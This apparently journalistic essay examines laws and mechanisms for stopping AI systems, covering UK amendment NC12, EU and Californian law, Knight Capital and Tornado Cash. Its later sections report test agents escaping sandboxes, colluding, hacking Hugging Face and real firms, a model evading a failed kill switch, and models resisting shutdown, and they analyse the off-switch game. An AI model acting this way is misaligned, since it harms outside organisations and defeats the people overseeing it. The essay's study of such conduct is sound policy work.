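A parliament can create the authority to stop an AI system simply by passing a law, unlike the other four links between noticing a problem and withstanding the effects of the remedy. British factory inspectors have had similar authority since the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974. An inspector who believes that an activity carries a risk of serious personal injury can serve a prohibition notice on whoever controls it. The notice can take effect immediately, and ignoring it is a crime. The recipient may appeal to an employment tribunal, but the notice normally stays in force while the tribunal considers the case.

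Any power to stop something needs a trigger, which is the event or risk that makes an order lawful, and a standard of proof, which sets how sure the decider must be. Someone has to decide, and who that is affects how quickly an order can be given. An inspector on the factory floor can act in minutes, but a minister needs a briefing first, and a judge has to hear both sides. Someone else must have a duty to obey. Finally, somebody outside the decision should review it afterwards, so that a mistaken or abusive order does not last.

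Deciding who must obey an order to stop is unusually hard with AI. A lathe has one owner and stands in one place, but a single AI agent may involve a developer in California that trained the model, a company that runs it in a data centre in Ireland, and a water company in Yorkshire that gave it a task. The water company can disconnect the agent from its pumps but cannot stop it working for anyone else. The data centre's operator can cut the power to its machines, but this also stops everything else running on them. The developer can withdraw the model from all its customers, but only if it has not published the model's parameters.

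### Amendment NC12

Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill tightens security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and extends them to data centres. In spring 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed amendment NC12, *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, which would add a power to shut AI systems down. Seven other Labour MPs, two Conservatives, a Plaid Cymru MP and an independent sponsored it. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reported that ControlAI, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, also backed it. Lord Goldsmith had already raised the idea in a House of Lords debate in January, when he asked whether data centres should have emergency shutdown mechanisms, as nuclear power plants do (Hansard, 2026).

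NC12 would allow ministers to make regulations that "may confer" on the Secretary of State (in British law, any senior cabinet minister with that title) a power to direct the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems that they run. No one could use NC12 to order a shutdown until regulations conferred that power, and a government that disliked the power could choose never to make them.

The minister could use the power only in an "AI security or operational emergency", which requires reasonable grounds to believe three things together:

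- A relevant network or information system has suffered a security or operational compromise.
- An AI system that a data centre runs has caused the compromise or contributed to it, whether autonomously or not.
- The compromise poses a catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is one with a "reasonable likelihood" of causing or contributing to large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure or essential services, significant degradation of national security, defence or intelligence capabilities, or severe, large-scale harm to human life. This threshold is far below extinction, and a week-long regional blackout would probably meet it. The standard of proof is also low, since the minister would not have to show that a catastrophe was probable, or know whether the AI had acted alone or a hacker was using it.

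In other ways the trigger is narrow. The compromise must already have happened, and the AI system must be available either to a substantial number of people in the UK or to essential services, which excludes a model that a company is still training or uses only internally. This does not fit the claim of ControlAI's chief executive, Andrea Miotti, who argued in a post quoted by Computer Weekly that the amendment would help in a case where the government believed someone was developing superintelligent AI "on UK soil". Under the text as tabled, ministers could make that developer's data centre hold drills, but they could not shut it down over a system that nobody outside the company could use.

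Most of NC12 concerns preparation. The regulations would have to make data-centre operators install the equipment needed for a shutdown, set up secure channels for the minister's orders, and hold regular exercises. After a shutdown, an operator could reopen only once it had reported the incident and taken steps to prevent another. Breaching these requirements would be an offence. If the minister reasonably believed that someone had committed this offence or was about to, officials could close premises and turn systems off themselves.

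The drafting leaves two gaps. The offence covers the preparatory requirements, but NC12 does not expressly make it an offence to ignore the shutdown order itself. Regulations could add this, because the amendment's list of requirements is open-ended. The right to go to the High Court is also limited. When officials have used their enforcement powers, the minister must give the operator written reasons and tell it that it can apply to the court, which may confirm, vary or cancel what the officials required and order compensation. An operator that simply obeys the order gets no such right from the amendment and would have to rely on judicial review, the ordinary procedure for challenging official decisions.

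The minister would have to lay a report before Parliament within seven days, setting out the order and the reasons for it, and take all reasonable steps to arrange a debate in each House. The amendment requires no vote and sets no expiry date for a shutdown. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004, Britain's general law for emergencies, is stricter. Emergency regulations under that act lapse seven days after ministers lay them before Parliament unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case.

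The 2004 act may also make part of NC12 redundant. It already lets ministers temporarily prohibit specified activities when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, and running a particular data centre could arguably be one of them. But regulations written overnight cannot supply a tested switch or an operator who has practised using it, so NC12's drills and equipment are probably more valuable than the legal power it would create.

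### The government's refusal and its own amendments

The government did not endorse NC12, and the Commons had not considered it by 3 June. In the Lords, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones put forward his own version. By 7 September, peers were calling for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems, according to *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026). The Cabinet Office rejected their call on 11 September on the grounds that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off", according to *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (Lloyd, 2026).

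That could mean that the country relies on AI too heavily to do without it, but nobody had proposed doing without it. NC12 would shut down a particular system or data centre in an emergency and leave the rest running. The objection could also be that a British order does not reach machines abroad, which is true and a much better argument.

The refusal seems inconsistent with the powers the government had asked Parliament for less than three weeks earlier. *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* (Martin, 2026) describes government amendments to the same bill, published on 24 August. They would let a senior minister, on national security grounds, order companies in critical sectors to stop buying from a supplier, restrict the use of its products or services, or disable or remove installed equipment. The government adapted the power from one it had used against Huawei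 equipment in 5G networks, and extended it to energy, water, transport, health and data centres.

If the supplier sells AI models, such an order would presumably cut its model off from Britain's hospitals or power stations, which would achieve much of what a shutdown is meant to do. The order binds the customer, so it works wherever the model runs.

It would also involve more secrecy than anything in NC12. Ministers would publish a notice naming the company that received the order, but not the supplier. They would have no duty to send the supplier a copy, and they could bar the company from discussing it. An MP who knew that a water company had received an order, but not whose product it concerned, would have little chance of judging whether the order was justified.

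On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* that the government was considering how the bill could better guard against cyber and loss-of-control risks from AI, for example through the reporting of near misses. The government had also begun to plan its response to AI agents that cause serious harm. A major incident of this kind could spread faster and wider than the incidents governments are designed to handle, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Narayan advised any company that could not control the risks "do not release the system", but had no statutory power to forbid a release.

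A week later the government tabled a clause of its own. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes an amendment of 19 October that would help the government understand AI security incidents and prevent repeats, with secondary legislation and a consultation to follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes what seems to be the same amendment in far more alarming terms, as a power over AI companies anywhere in the world. By Smith's account, the government could inspect those companies, test their platforms, require them to test their models, and sanction them if they refused. The power works through their customers, because a model and its developer could both count as critical suppliers under the bill if a British energy company or data centre uses the model.

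Smith's complaint about procedure is fair. The government introduced the clause at the last stage that allowed substantive amendments, and Smith expected only one real day of scrutiny, 26 October. Smith's argument that regulatory friction holds back model releases is weaker. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US. But Britain had no dedicated AI statute, so such a statute cannot have caused the 7%, though other laws may have contributed.

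As Smith describes it, the clause grants a power to investigate and punish. It might well make developers more careful, but it does not let a minister order a system to stop.

### What Parliament and the Prime Minister proposed in November

A Commons committee still regarded that power as missing a month after the October clause appeared. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which Parliament published as HC 689 on 18 November, lists ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety, including the lack of powers to restrict or halt deployment. The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, relies on the voluntary cooperation of the companies that make them. The committee points out that this does not guarantee access to a model before its release, or any action when the institute and the company disagree about its safety.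 The company currently decides in such cases, and the committee wants a government accountable to Parliament to decide instead.

The committee lists irreversible release as a separate gap. A company that offers a model over the internet can withdraw it later, but once it publishes the parameters, anyone can keep a copy, and an order to the developer cannot recall those copies. An order works reliably on an open-weight model only if it comes before release, when there is evidence of what the model could do but no damage has occurred. NC12 could not provide for such an order because it requires that a compromise has already happened. The committee adds that Chinese developers are publishing more and more of these models.

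The list also includes gaps in evidence. Britain has no mandatory reporting of AI incidents, no statutory right to examine models and no independent verification of companies' safety claims. Without these, a minister with the power to halt deployment would often have to wait for a company to volunteer evidence against itself. In July, OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan about the incident on 4 September. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asks what reporting requirements exist for such incidents and whether voluntary commitments are still enough.

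Some in Parliament want a different decision-maker. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that many British regulators deal with some of the harms of AI and that no single body coordinates them. In the committee's announcement, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), its chair, Sobel, called for a single AI regulator with the "teeth" to enforce the rules. A specialist regulator could probably judge a technical emergency faster than a minister could, though voters cannot remove it.

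On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, gave evidence to the Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of the Commons committees. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four "guardrails" that Burnham wants other countries to accept:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
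- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good ends and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

In the transcript *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the Prime Minister quoted a letter from the AI Security Institute, which believed, while remaining "highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them. Of the four guardrails, the promise that people can "step in" is the closest to a power to stop an AI system. The announcement does not specify who would step in, on what evidence or under which law.

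A British law on the subject is not imminent either. The government will seek international agreement before it introduces dedicated AI legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill was still not law on 30 November, when the government promised to pass it and to table another amendment committing itself to review whether the new rules should cover government services. Until that review ends, a benefits agency run by AI agents may fall outside the rules that would apply to a water company.

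### An order under NC12, from first evidence to shutdown

Suppose NC12 had become law and ministers had written the regulations. Three English water companies use agents from one American supplier to control their pumps, and the agents run in a data centre near Slough. At two on a Sunday morning, the agents start lowering the pressure across several towns and locking engineers out of their accounts.

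1. An engineer at one company sees the pressure fall and suspects a faulty sensor. The bill would require companies to report serious attacks within 24 hours, but the engineer does not know that this is one. Two other companies have the same trouble, and nobody has yet connected the three cases.
2. By mid-morning officials suspect the agents. They need not establish whether the agents are misaligned or a hacker has taken them over, since NC12 covers both. They do need grounds to believe that the agents are involved at all. The best evidence is in the supplier's logs in the United States, and NC12 does not oblige the supplier to hand them over.
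3. Government lawyers consider whether the risk is catastrophic. Three towns without water for a morning may not amount to large-scale disruption, while thirty towns without water for a week surely would. Waiting strengthens the legal case and lets the damage grow.
4. The Secretary of State has to choose what to shut down. Stopping only the agents would be best, but some data-centre operators merely rent out space and power and cannot tell which of their tenants' machines run what. Shutting the whole building is simpler, and it might take a hospital's records offline. Somebody has to find out on a Sunday what else is in there.
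5. The order goes out over the secure channel. An operator that has practised may need only minutes. If it refuses, or doubts that the order is genuine, officials have to travel to Slough.
6. The machines go off, provided that the switch works and no copy of the agents has started up elsewhere.
7. Within a week the minister reports to Parliament. The operator may reopen after reporting the incident and taking measures against a repeat, but NC12 leaves it to the regulations to settle who judges whether those measures are good enough.

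On these assumptions, a day could easily pass before anyone tries to shut the system down, and most of that time would be spent working out what is happening. The drills shorten only the fifth step, already one of the quickest. A duty to report odd behaviour by agents and a right to see the supplier's logs would probably save more time than the shutdown power. HC 689 lists incident reporting and access to models among the things Britain lacks.

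Each water company may legally disconnect its own agents at any time without a minister's order, and this is the fastest lawful way to protect the pumps. An order matters when the company does not notice the problem, refuses to act, or has no other way to run its pumps. In the last case, the order may itself cause harm.

### Powers in the European Union and the United States

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems, which include software for deciding who gets public benefits, to design them so that a person can intervene or halt them "through a ‘stop’ button or a similar procedure". That person works for whoever uses the system. National authorities can also require a company, under Article 79, to correct, withdraw or recall a system that presents a risk. The act as passed in 2024 set August 2026 as the start date for most duties on high-risk systems.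 In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as benefits and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The Commission itself decides whether to act against general-purpose models, the large models that companies adapt to many uses. Under Article 93, it may "request" that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is "necessary and appropriate". A provider that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers have applied since 2 August 2026.

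The European Commission's powers under Article 93 of the EU AI Act resemble those that authorities use against unsafe toys. The Commission may first evaluate the model and hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. A model withdrawn from the European market can still run everywhere else. Article 93 is a lawful way to remove a model whose dangers have become clear over some months, but it would be little help if an AI system controlling pumps had to be stopped immediately.

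California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It counts a model that evades its developer's control among the possible causes. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but nobody can use SB 53 to order a model to stop. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers, before they began training a model, to be able to shut it down completely,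 but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

In Washington, comparable powers are still proposals. In October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that under this draft the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. NC12 would instead let a minister act first and answer to judges later. Requiring a court's approval first protects companies much better against a government with a grudge, which Anthropic has reason to value after its dispute with the Pentagon, but the government would have to prove imminence in court while the emergency continues. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said it would rewrite that part.

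The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would have Congress decide in advance which AI systems to prohibit. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Such a ban would not require proof that a particular system is about to cause harm. It would depend instead on the definition of a precursor, which critics think is broad enough to include today's AI, as Reason's headline indicates.

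| Law or proposal | Who decides | What they can order | Who must obey | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NC12 (UK) | Secretary of State | Shutdown of a data centre or of AI systems in it | Data-centre operators | The government rejected the idea |
| August amendments (UK) | A senior minister | An end to buying or using a supplier's products | Companies in critical sectors | Part of the debate on a bill that is not yet law |
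| October clause (UK) | The government | Inspection and testing, with sanctions for refusal | AI developers that count as critical suppliers | Part of the debate on the same bill |
| AI Act, Article 93 (EU) | European Commission | Restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU | In force |
| SB 53 (California) | Nobody | No order to stop, only reports and penalties | Large developers | In force |
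| Anthropic's draft (US) | A court, at the government's request | A block on a model | Developers | Draft |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (US) | Congress, in advance | A ban on superintelligent AI and its precursors | Developers | Not law |

The US government can also act as a customer, as President Trump did when he told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Such an order needs no AI statute, but it applies only to the government's own use.

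### Orders that stop at the border

HC 689 says that American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models, "outwith the UK's jurisdictional reach". This is the strongest argument against a British power to stop AI, because ministers cannot send the police abroad to enforce it. In the January debate recorded in Hansard, Baroness Kidron warned more broadly of AI in infrastructure "that the state can neither inspect nor exit". Kelly's article similarly argues that a kill switch would leave British firms as reliant on foreign technology as before.

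The strength of the objection depends on where the harmful system is and how it reaches Britain. The objection is decisive when an attack comes from abroad. In November somebody attacked the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays British benefits, and Burnham said the speed and nature of the attack suggested the use of AI tools. If those tools ran on foreign machines, ministers could not have used NC12 to order anyone to stop them, though they could still have defended the department's systems and asked another government for help.

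If a foreign model runs in a British data centre, British law can reach its operator, whatever the developer's nationality. Miotti had this case in mind when arguing that a country is not truly sovereign over AI "if it can't pull the plug" on threats arising on its own soil. An intermediate case, which may be the most common, is a British hospital or water company that uses a model running abroad. NC12 cannot be used to stop the model, but an order like those in the August amendments can make the hospital or water company disconnect from it. The model keeps running for its other users, but the British service no longer depends on it.

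Partial powers protect domestic services, as their supporters argue, and the Cabinet Office's remark about turning AI off is not a good reason to do without them. The protection is weaker if the service cannot run without the model, or if the foreign supplier responds to such orders by leaving the British market. The EU can press foreign companies harder because they have more customers there. But under Article 93 a provider can still choose to obey, pay a fine or leave, and none of these necessarily stops the model outside Europe.

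The US federal government and California have the most direct reach over many of the leading models, but neither has a statute written for ordering one to stop. Britain hopes to close the gap by agreement. At the United Nations in September, Burnham offered to act as an "honest broker" for a single set of global standards, hours after Trump had told the same assembly that he would resist attempts to rein in what he called "super intelligence", according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. But Britain itself had not signed a Finland-led declaration calling for AI to remain under human control, Wingate (2026) reported that month in *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*.

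Seeking an international agreement makes sense, because it is the only lawful way for Britain to stop a system that runs in a country unwilling to act alone. But it is a poor reason to delay domestic law, because Britain doesn't need a treaty to make a water company in Yorkshire disconnect an AI agent from its pumps.

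## Why an order to stop may fail to take effect

A shutdown order can fail even when it is lawful and the person who receives it is eager to obey. The system may do its damage before people work out what to switch off. Copies may be running on machines that the order does not reach. Sometimes nobody is technically able to alter or remove the system. The system may also act to prevent the shutdown.

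### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a fault in its trading software. The software was not AI, and nobody had attacked it. Knight controlled the servers it ran on, and its managers needed no one's permission to turn them off. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, described the events of that morning in its order against the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

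The program took customers' orders for shares, split them into smaller orders and sent these to the exchanges. It still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function had once counted the shares already traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to a different part of the program and did not test whether the old function still worked. In late July 2012 a technician installed new code that was meant to replace it, and missed one of the eight servers. Knight had no written rule that a second person should check. The fault then developed as follows:

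- At 8:01 a.m. an internal system began sending staff automatic e-mails that named the program and an error. It sent 97 of them before the market opened. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.
- At 9:30 the market opened. The eighth server never registered that an order was complete, so it went on sending new ones. Senior staff saw large holdings pile up in an account with a limit of $2 million, but their monitoring screen did not display the limit and could not block orders.
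- Over the next three-quarters of an hour, technicians searched for the cause while the program went on trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which set off the old function on those servers too.
- By the time Knight stopped the program, it had turned 212 customer orders into four million trades in 154 stocks. The firm held about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

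The program made roughly 1,500 trades a second, and the eventual loss averaged about $10 million a minute. The trades also hurt other investors by moving the prices of 37 stocks by more than 10%.

Knight's staff tried to redirect the program when they could have stopped it. To repair it they had to understand the fault, and they made things worse because they misunderstood it. They could have disconnected the program from the market without knowing what was wrong, though some customers would have had to wait, since Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Nobody had decided in advance when a malfunction would justify that disruption. The SEC found that the technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system, and that Knight had given them none. One of the firm's trading groups already had strategies that shut down automatically when their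 results passed a limit. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first case under a rule on brokers' access to markets.

When software acts this fast, people have to decide beforehand when it should stop and build that decision into the machine. The drills that amendment NC12 would require in Britain would make operators quicker, but Knight would still have lost about $50 million if a practised operator had taken five minutes to stop its program. An automatic limit acts in time, but somebody must choose a threshold that separates trouble from an unusually busy day, and staff are tempted to disable a limit that trips too often. Knight could have set its limit easily by comparing the number of orders leaving the program with the number entering it. A benefits agency run by AI agents could cap the number of payments its agents may suspend in a day. That cap would catch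 a sudden surge of errors, but not unfair decisions made steadily in small numbers.

### Copies that nobody can recall

A language model is a large file of numbers, called parameters, and some fairly ordinary software that runs it. Once a developer publishes the parameters, anyone who downloads a copy can run it without further contact with the developer. The developer can delete the original file and stop issuing updates, but it has no list of who holds copies and no way to delete them. People can also retrain a copy, which may remove its safety training, and publish the result under a new name.

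An order to recall an open-weight model would therefore work on those inclined to obey it. A hospital would delete its copy, while a gang of fraudsters would keep theirs. Governments still have several ways to make the model harder to use, and each has gaps:

- They can order platforms to stop distributing the model. Newcomers would then find it harder to obtain, although people could still pass copies to one another directly.
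- They can forbid cloud companies to host it. Most businesses rent their computing power, so this would remove much of the ordinary use. But a cloud company may not recognise a retrained copy.
- They can restrict the sale of advanced chips. The largest models need hundreds of gigabytes of fast memory, which few people have at home. Chips that people already own remain in use, however, and engineers keep finding ways to run large models on less hardware.
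- They can prohibit hospitals, banks and public agencies from using it, and check that they comply.

Restrictions on computing power limit the scale of harm better than they prevent it. Someone with one machine can run one copy slowly, but running ten thousand agents at once takes a data centre or many stolen computers, which makes the operator much easier to find. The minimum hardware needed to run a capable model is also falling. A commenter on Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) wrote that four desktop machines built for AI were enough to run GLM-5.2, a capable Chinese open-weight model.

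The disclosure itself contains a good argument for open-weight models. After OpenAI's agents broke in that July, Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models. The suppliers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own servers and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, where they would normally have needed days. None of the stolen credentials in those records left the company's own systems. A model that no supplier can switch off is hard to control for exactly the reason that made it dependable here. (The Pentagon's complaint about Anthropic was that a supplier might one day do the switching off.)

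Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering a ban on open-source models. Such a ban could reduce new releases and keep models off American platforms, but it would not affect the copies people already have. A government that imposed it before any such model had done serious harm would be prohibiting a useful product based on a forecast of harm.

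### Software without an operator

Somebody runs each copy of even a recalled model, but nobody runs Tornado Cash, a service on the Ethereum blockchain that mixes many people's deposits so that outsiders cannot tell who paid whom. It consists of smart contracts, which are programs stored on the blockchain that run automatically whenever someone sends them a transaction. In 2020 its developers gave up their power to change the central contracts, which made them "immutable". After that, nobody could alter them, remove them or refuse a customer.

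People used the service for ordinary privacy and for laundering stolen money. In August 2022 the US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, forbade Americans to deal with it, alleging that North Korean state hackers had laundered more than $455 million through it. The sanctions covered the website and a list of blockchain addresses, including those of the contracts. Use of the service fell sharply, but the contracts kept running because the Treasury had nobody it could order to stop them.

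Six users sued, lost in the district court and appealed. On 26 November 2024 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* in their favour. The sanctions rested on a 1977 law that lets the government block "property" in which a foreign person has an interest. According to *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions*, by Levin, McDonald and colleagues, the central holding was that immutable smart contracts are not property under that law. The court reasoned that property is something a person can own, and that nobody owns a program if nobody can keep others from using it. It therefore held that the Treasury had exceeded its authority, and left it to Congress to update the statute.

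The ruling was narrow because the users based their suit on Tornado Cash's immutable contracts, not on those that somebody could still change (Morgan Lewis, 2024). It also did not protect the people behind the service. Reed Smith, a law firm, observed that the ruling left the Justice Department's power to prosecute largely untouched, and Money Laundering News (2024) made the same point, noting that "invariably, people are involved in a technology". A Dutch court had already sentenced one developer, Alexey Pertsev, to more than five years in prison. The Treasury lifted its sanctions in March 2025. That August, a New York jury convicted another developer, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on the charges of money laundering and sanctions violations.

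None of this stopped the contracts. The developers had destroyed the ability to alter the program, and no legislature can restore it, although Congress could change the legal result by redefining property in a sentence or two. Institutions could still punish the developers and scare away customers, and losing customers harms a service that works better the more people use it. A program that did not depend on customers would be much less exposed to that pressure.

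An AI agent could not at present be ownerless in quite the same way. Language models are far too large to run on a blockchain, so they run on ordinary machines that somebody owns and powers. But an agent could keep its money and instructions on a blockchain. It might then rent computers under false names and move whenever a supplier closed its account. Each supplier could switch the agent off but would not know there was a reason to. Investigators would have to find the right machine before an order could have any effect, and find the new one after each move.

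### The off-switch game

A machine that pursues a goal has some reason to avoid being switched off, since it will not achieve the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell, is the best-known formal treatment of this problem. It examines when a machine trying to produce the best outcome would leave its off switch alone.

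In their game, a system can take an action but lacks information about whether its human overseer would want it. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the overseer to either allow it or switch the system off. Being switched off is worth zero. The system's goal is to do whatever is good for the overseer, who has better information about what that is.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. The system's choices then have these average values:

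- Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4.
- Deferring to an overseer who never errs is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, because the overseer allows the good action and blocks the bad one.
- Deferring to an overseer who misjudges a share *e* of cases is worth 0.8 × 10 × (1 − *e*) + 0.2 × (−20) × *e* = 8 − 12*e*.

Deferring is better than acting when 8 − 12*e* is more than 4, so *e* must be below one third. If the overseer is wrong in a quarter of cases, deferring is worth 5 and the system waits. If the overseer is wrong half the time, that value falls to 2 and the system goes ahead without asking. The system is still pursuing a good outcome, and its calculation that the overseer would make things worse is correct.

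The threshold depends heavily on how uncertain the system is. Suppose it becomes 99% sure that the action is good. Acting is then worth 9.7 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10.1*e*, so the system defers only to an overseer who errs in less than about 2% of cases. An overseer who was once reliable enough may therefore fall short when the system becomes more certain, even if the overseer's error rate has not changed. If a public agency lets its experienced staff go while it buys better AI, both changes make the system less likely to defer.

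The calculation rests on strong assumptions: the system's estimates are right, the overseer is equally likely to misjudge good actions and bad ones, nothing is lost by waiting, and the switch works. Knight's technicians had no time for anything like this exchange. Above all, the system must want what is good for the overseer. A misaligned system might value the action at +10 in every case. It would get 10 by acting and only 8 by deferring to a perfect overseer, who would block the action a fifth of the time, so no overseer would be good enough to make it defer. Ryan Carey showed in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) that a system meant to learn what people want can also lose its reason to defer if its designers make mistakes in specifying how it learns.

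Current language models learn their habits in training and are not built to solve this game, so a model might accept or resist a shutdown for reasons that have little to do with calculation. In tests, Palisade Research and others have found that some models interfere with a shutdown to finish a task, sometimes even after an explicit instruction to allow it, while others comply.

### The agent incidents of 2026

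Agents also began to cause problems that nobody was testing for. In 2026, agents under test at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reached or targeted real outside systems. Most were doing exercises in which a model must find hidden information by breaking into a simulated network. Testers usually turn off some safeguards for these exercises to learn the worst a model can do.

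The largest case began inside OpenAI, whose agents were supposed to stay off the internet and, in many of the tests, isolated from one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent first left a message for others on 12 May. A team at the company noticed forbidden messages and internet access late that month, but the leaders who later had to respond did not know about the agents' message board or what it meant. On 4 July the agents' activity brought down an internal service. OpenAI rebuilt it, closed some of the routes the agents had used, and resumed the tests, but by 11 July the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems.

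Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own AI-assisted monitoring and made it public on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July about the agents' attack on its own network, and the company began stopping the tests that day. It connected the agents to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July. By then nearly ten weeks had passed since the agents' first message, and Hugging Face had already removed them from its systems. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since adopted would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It had similar monitoring at the time but did not run it on these tests.

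The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, downloaded four private code repositories and read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). METR, which investigated independently, counted roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face directly over six days and about 1,200 that exchanged messages (Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026). The incident also affected other services, more of them than OpenAI first reported (ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape*, 2026). Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts, and OpenAI said the incident did not affect its customers' data.

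The agents were looking for answers to their test questions. Of the tasks they discussed with each other, 93% came from a set that no OpenAI model had solved, and they rarely gave up on a task even when it looked impossible. They also took orders from each other, so an institution that instructs a group like this cannot assume that it is the only one doing so. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, writing that it "should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm". Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and went ahead. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

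OpenAI responded by quarantining the parameters of the model mainly responsible, which it could do because it had never published them. For the most severe alerts, it also now expects staff to pause whatever the agents are doing unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Knight's technicians lacked this guidance, and it rightly makes stopping the default when staff are unsure. Still, automated systems can do a lot in 30 minutes. At Knight, a pause at that point would have come about two-thirds of the way through the trading. OpenAI says it is working towards shutdown procedures that need no human in severe cases.

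OpenAI had another failure a month later, on 20 September, when a research model escaped a restricted training environment and got onto the internet. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company needed two and a half hours to stop it. *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (TechSpot, 2026) adds that the company's kill switch failed and that it paused training of its most powerful models. Of all the year's incidents, this one best fits the description of an order that did not take effect, because OpenAI wanted the agent to stop and the kill switch did not work.

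Anthropic found its cases only because it went looking after OpenAI's disclosure. On 23 July it stopped all its hacking tests and began reviewing 141,006 test runs. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which its models had entered the systems of real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. The models mostly assumed the real systems were part of the exercise. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything.

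The harm in these cases was limited but real:

- In four runs of one exercise, a model took credentials from a company and gained access to several hundred rows of its data. It recognised each time that the company was real and carried on.
- A second model published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems and gave the model access to a security company's infrastructure. The registry that hosted the package removed it automatically after about an hour.
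- A third model broke into a company's web application and then stopped of its own accord, once it had concluded that the target was real.

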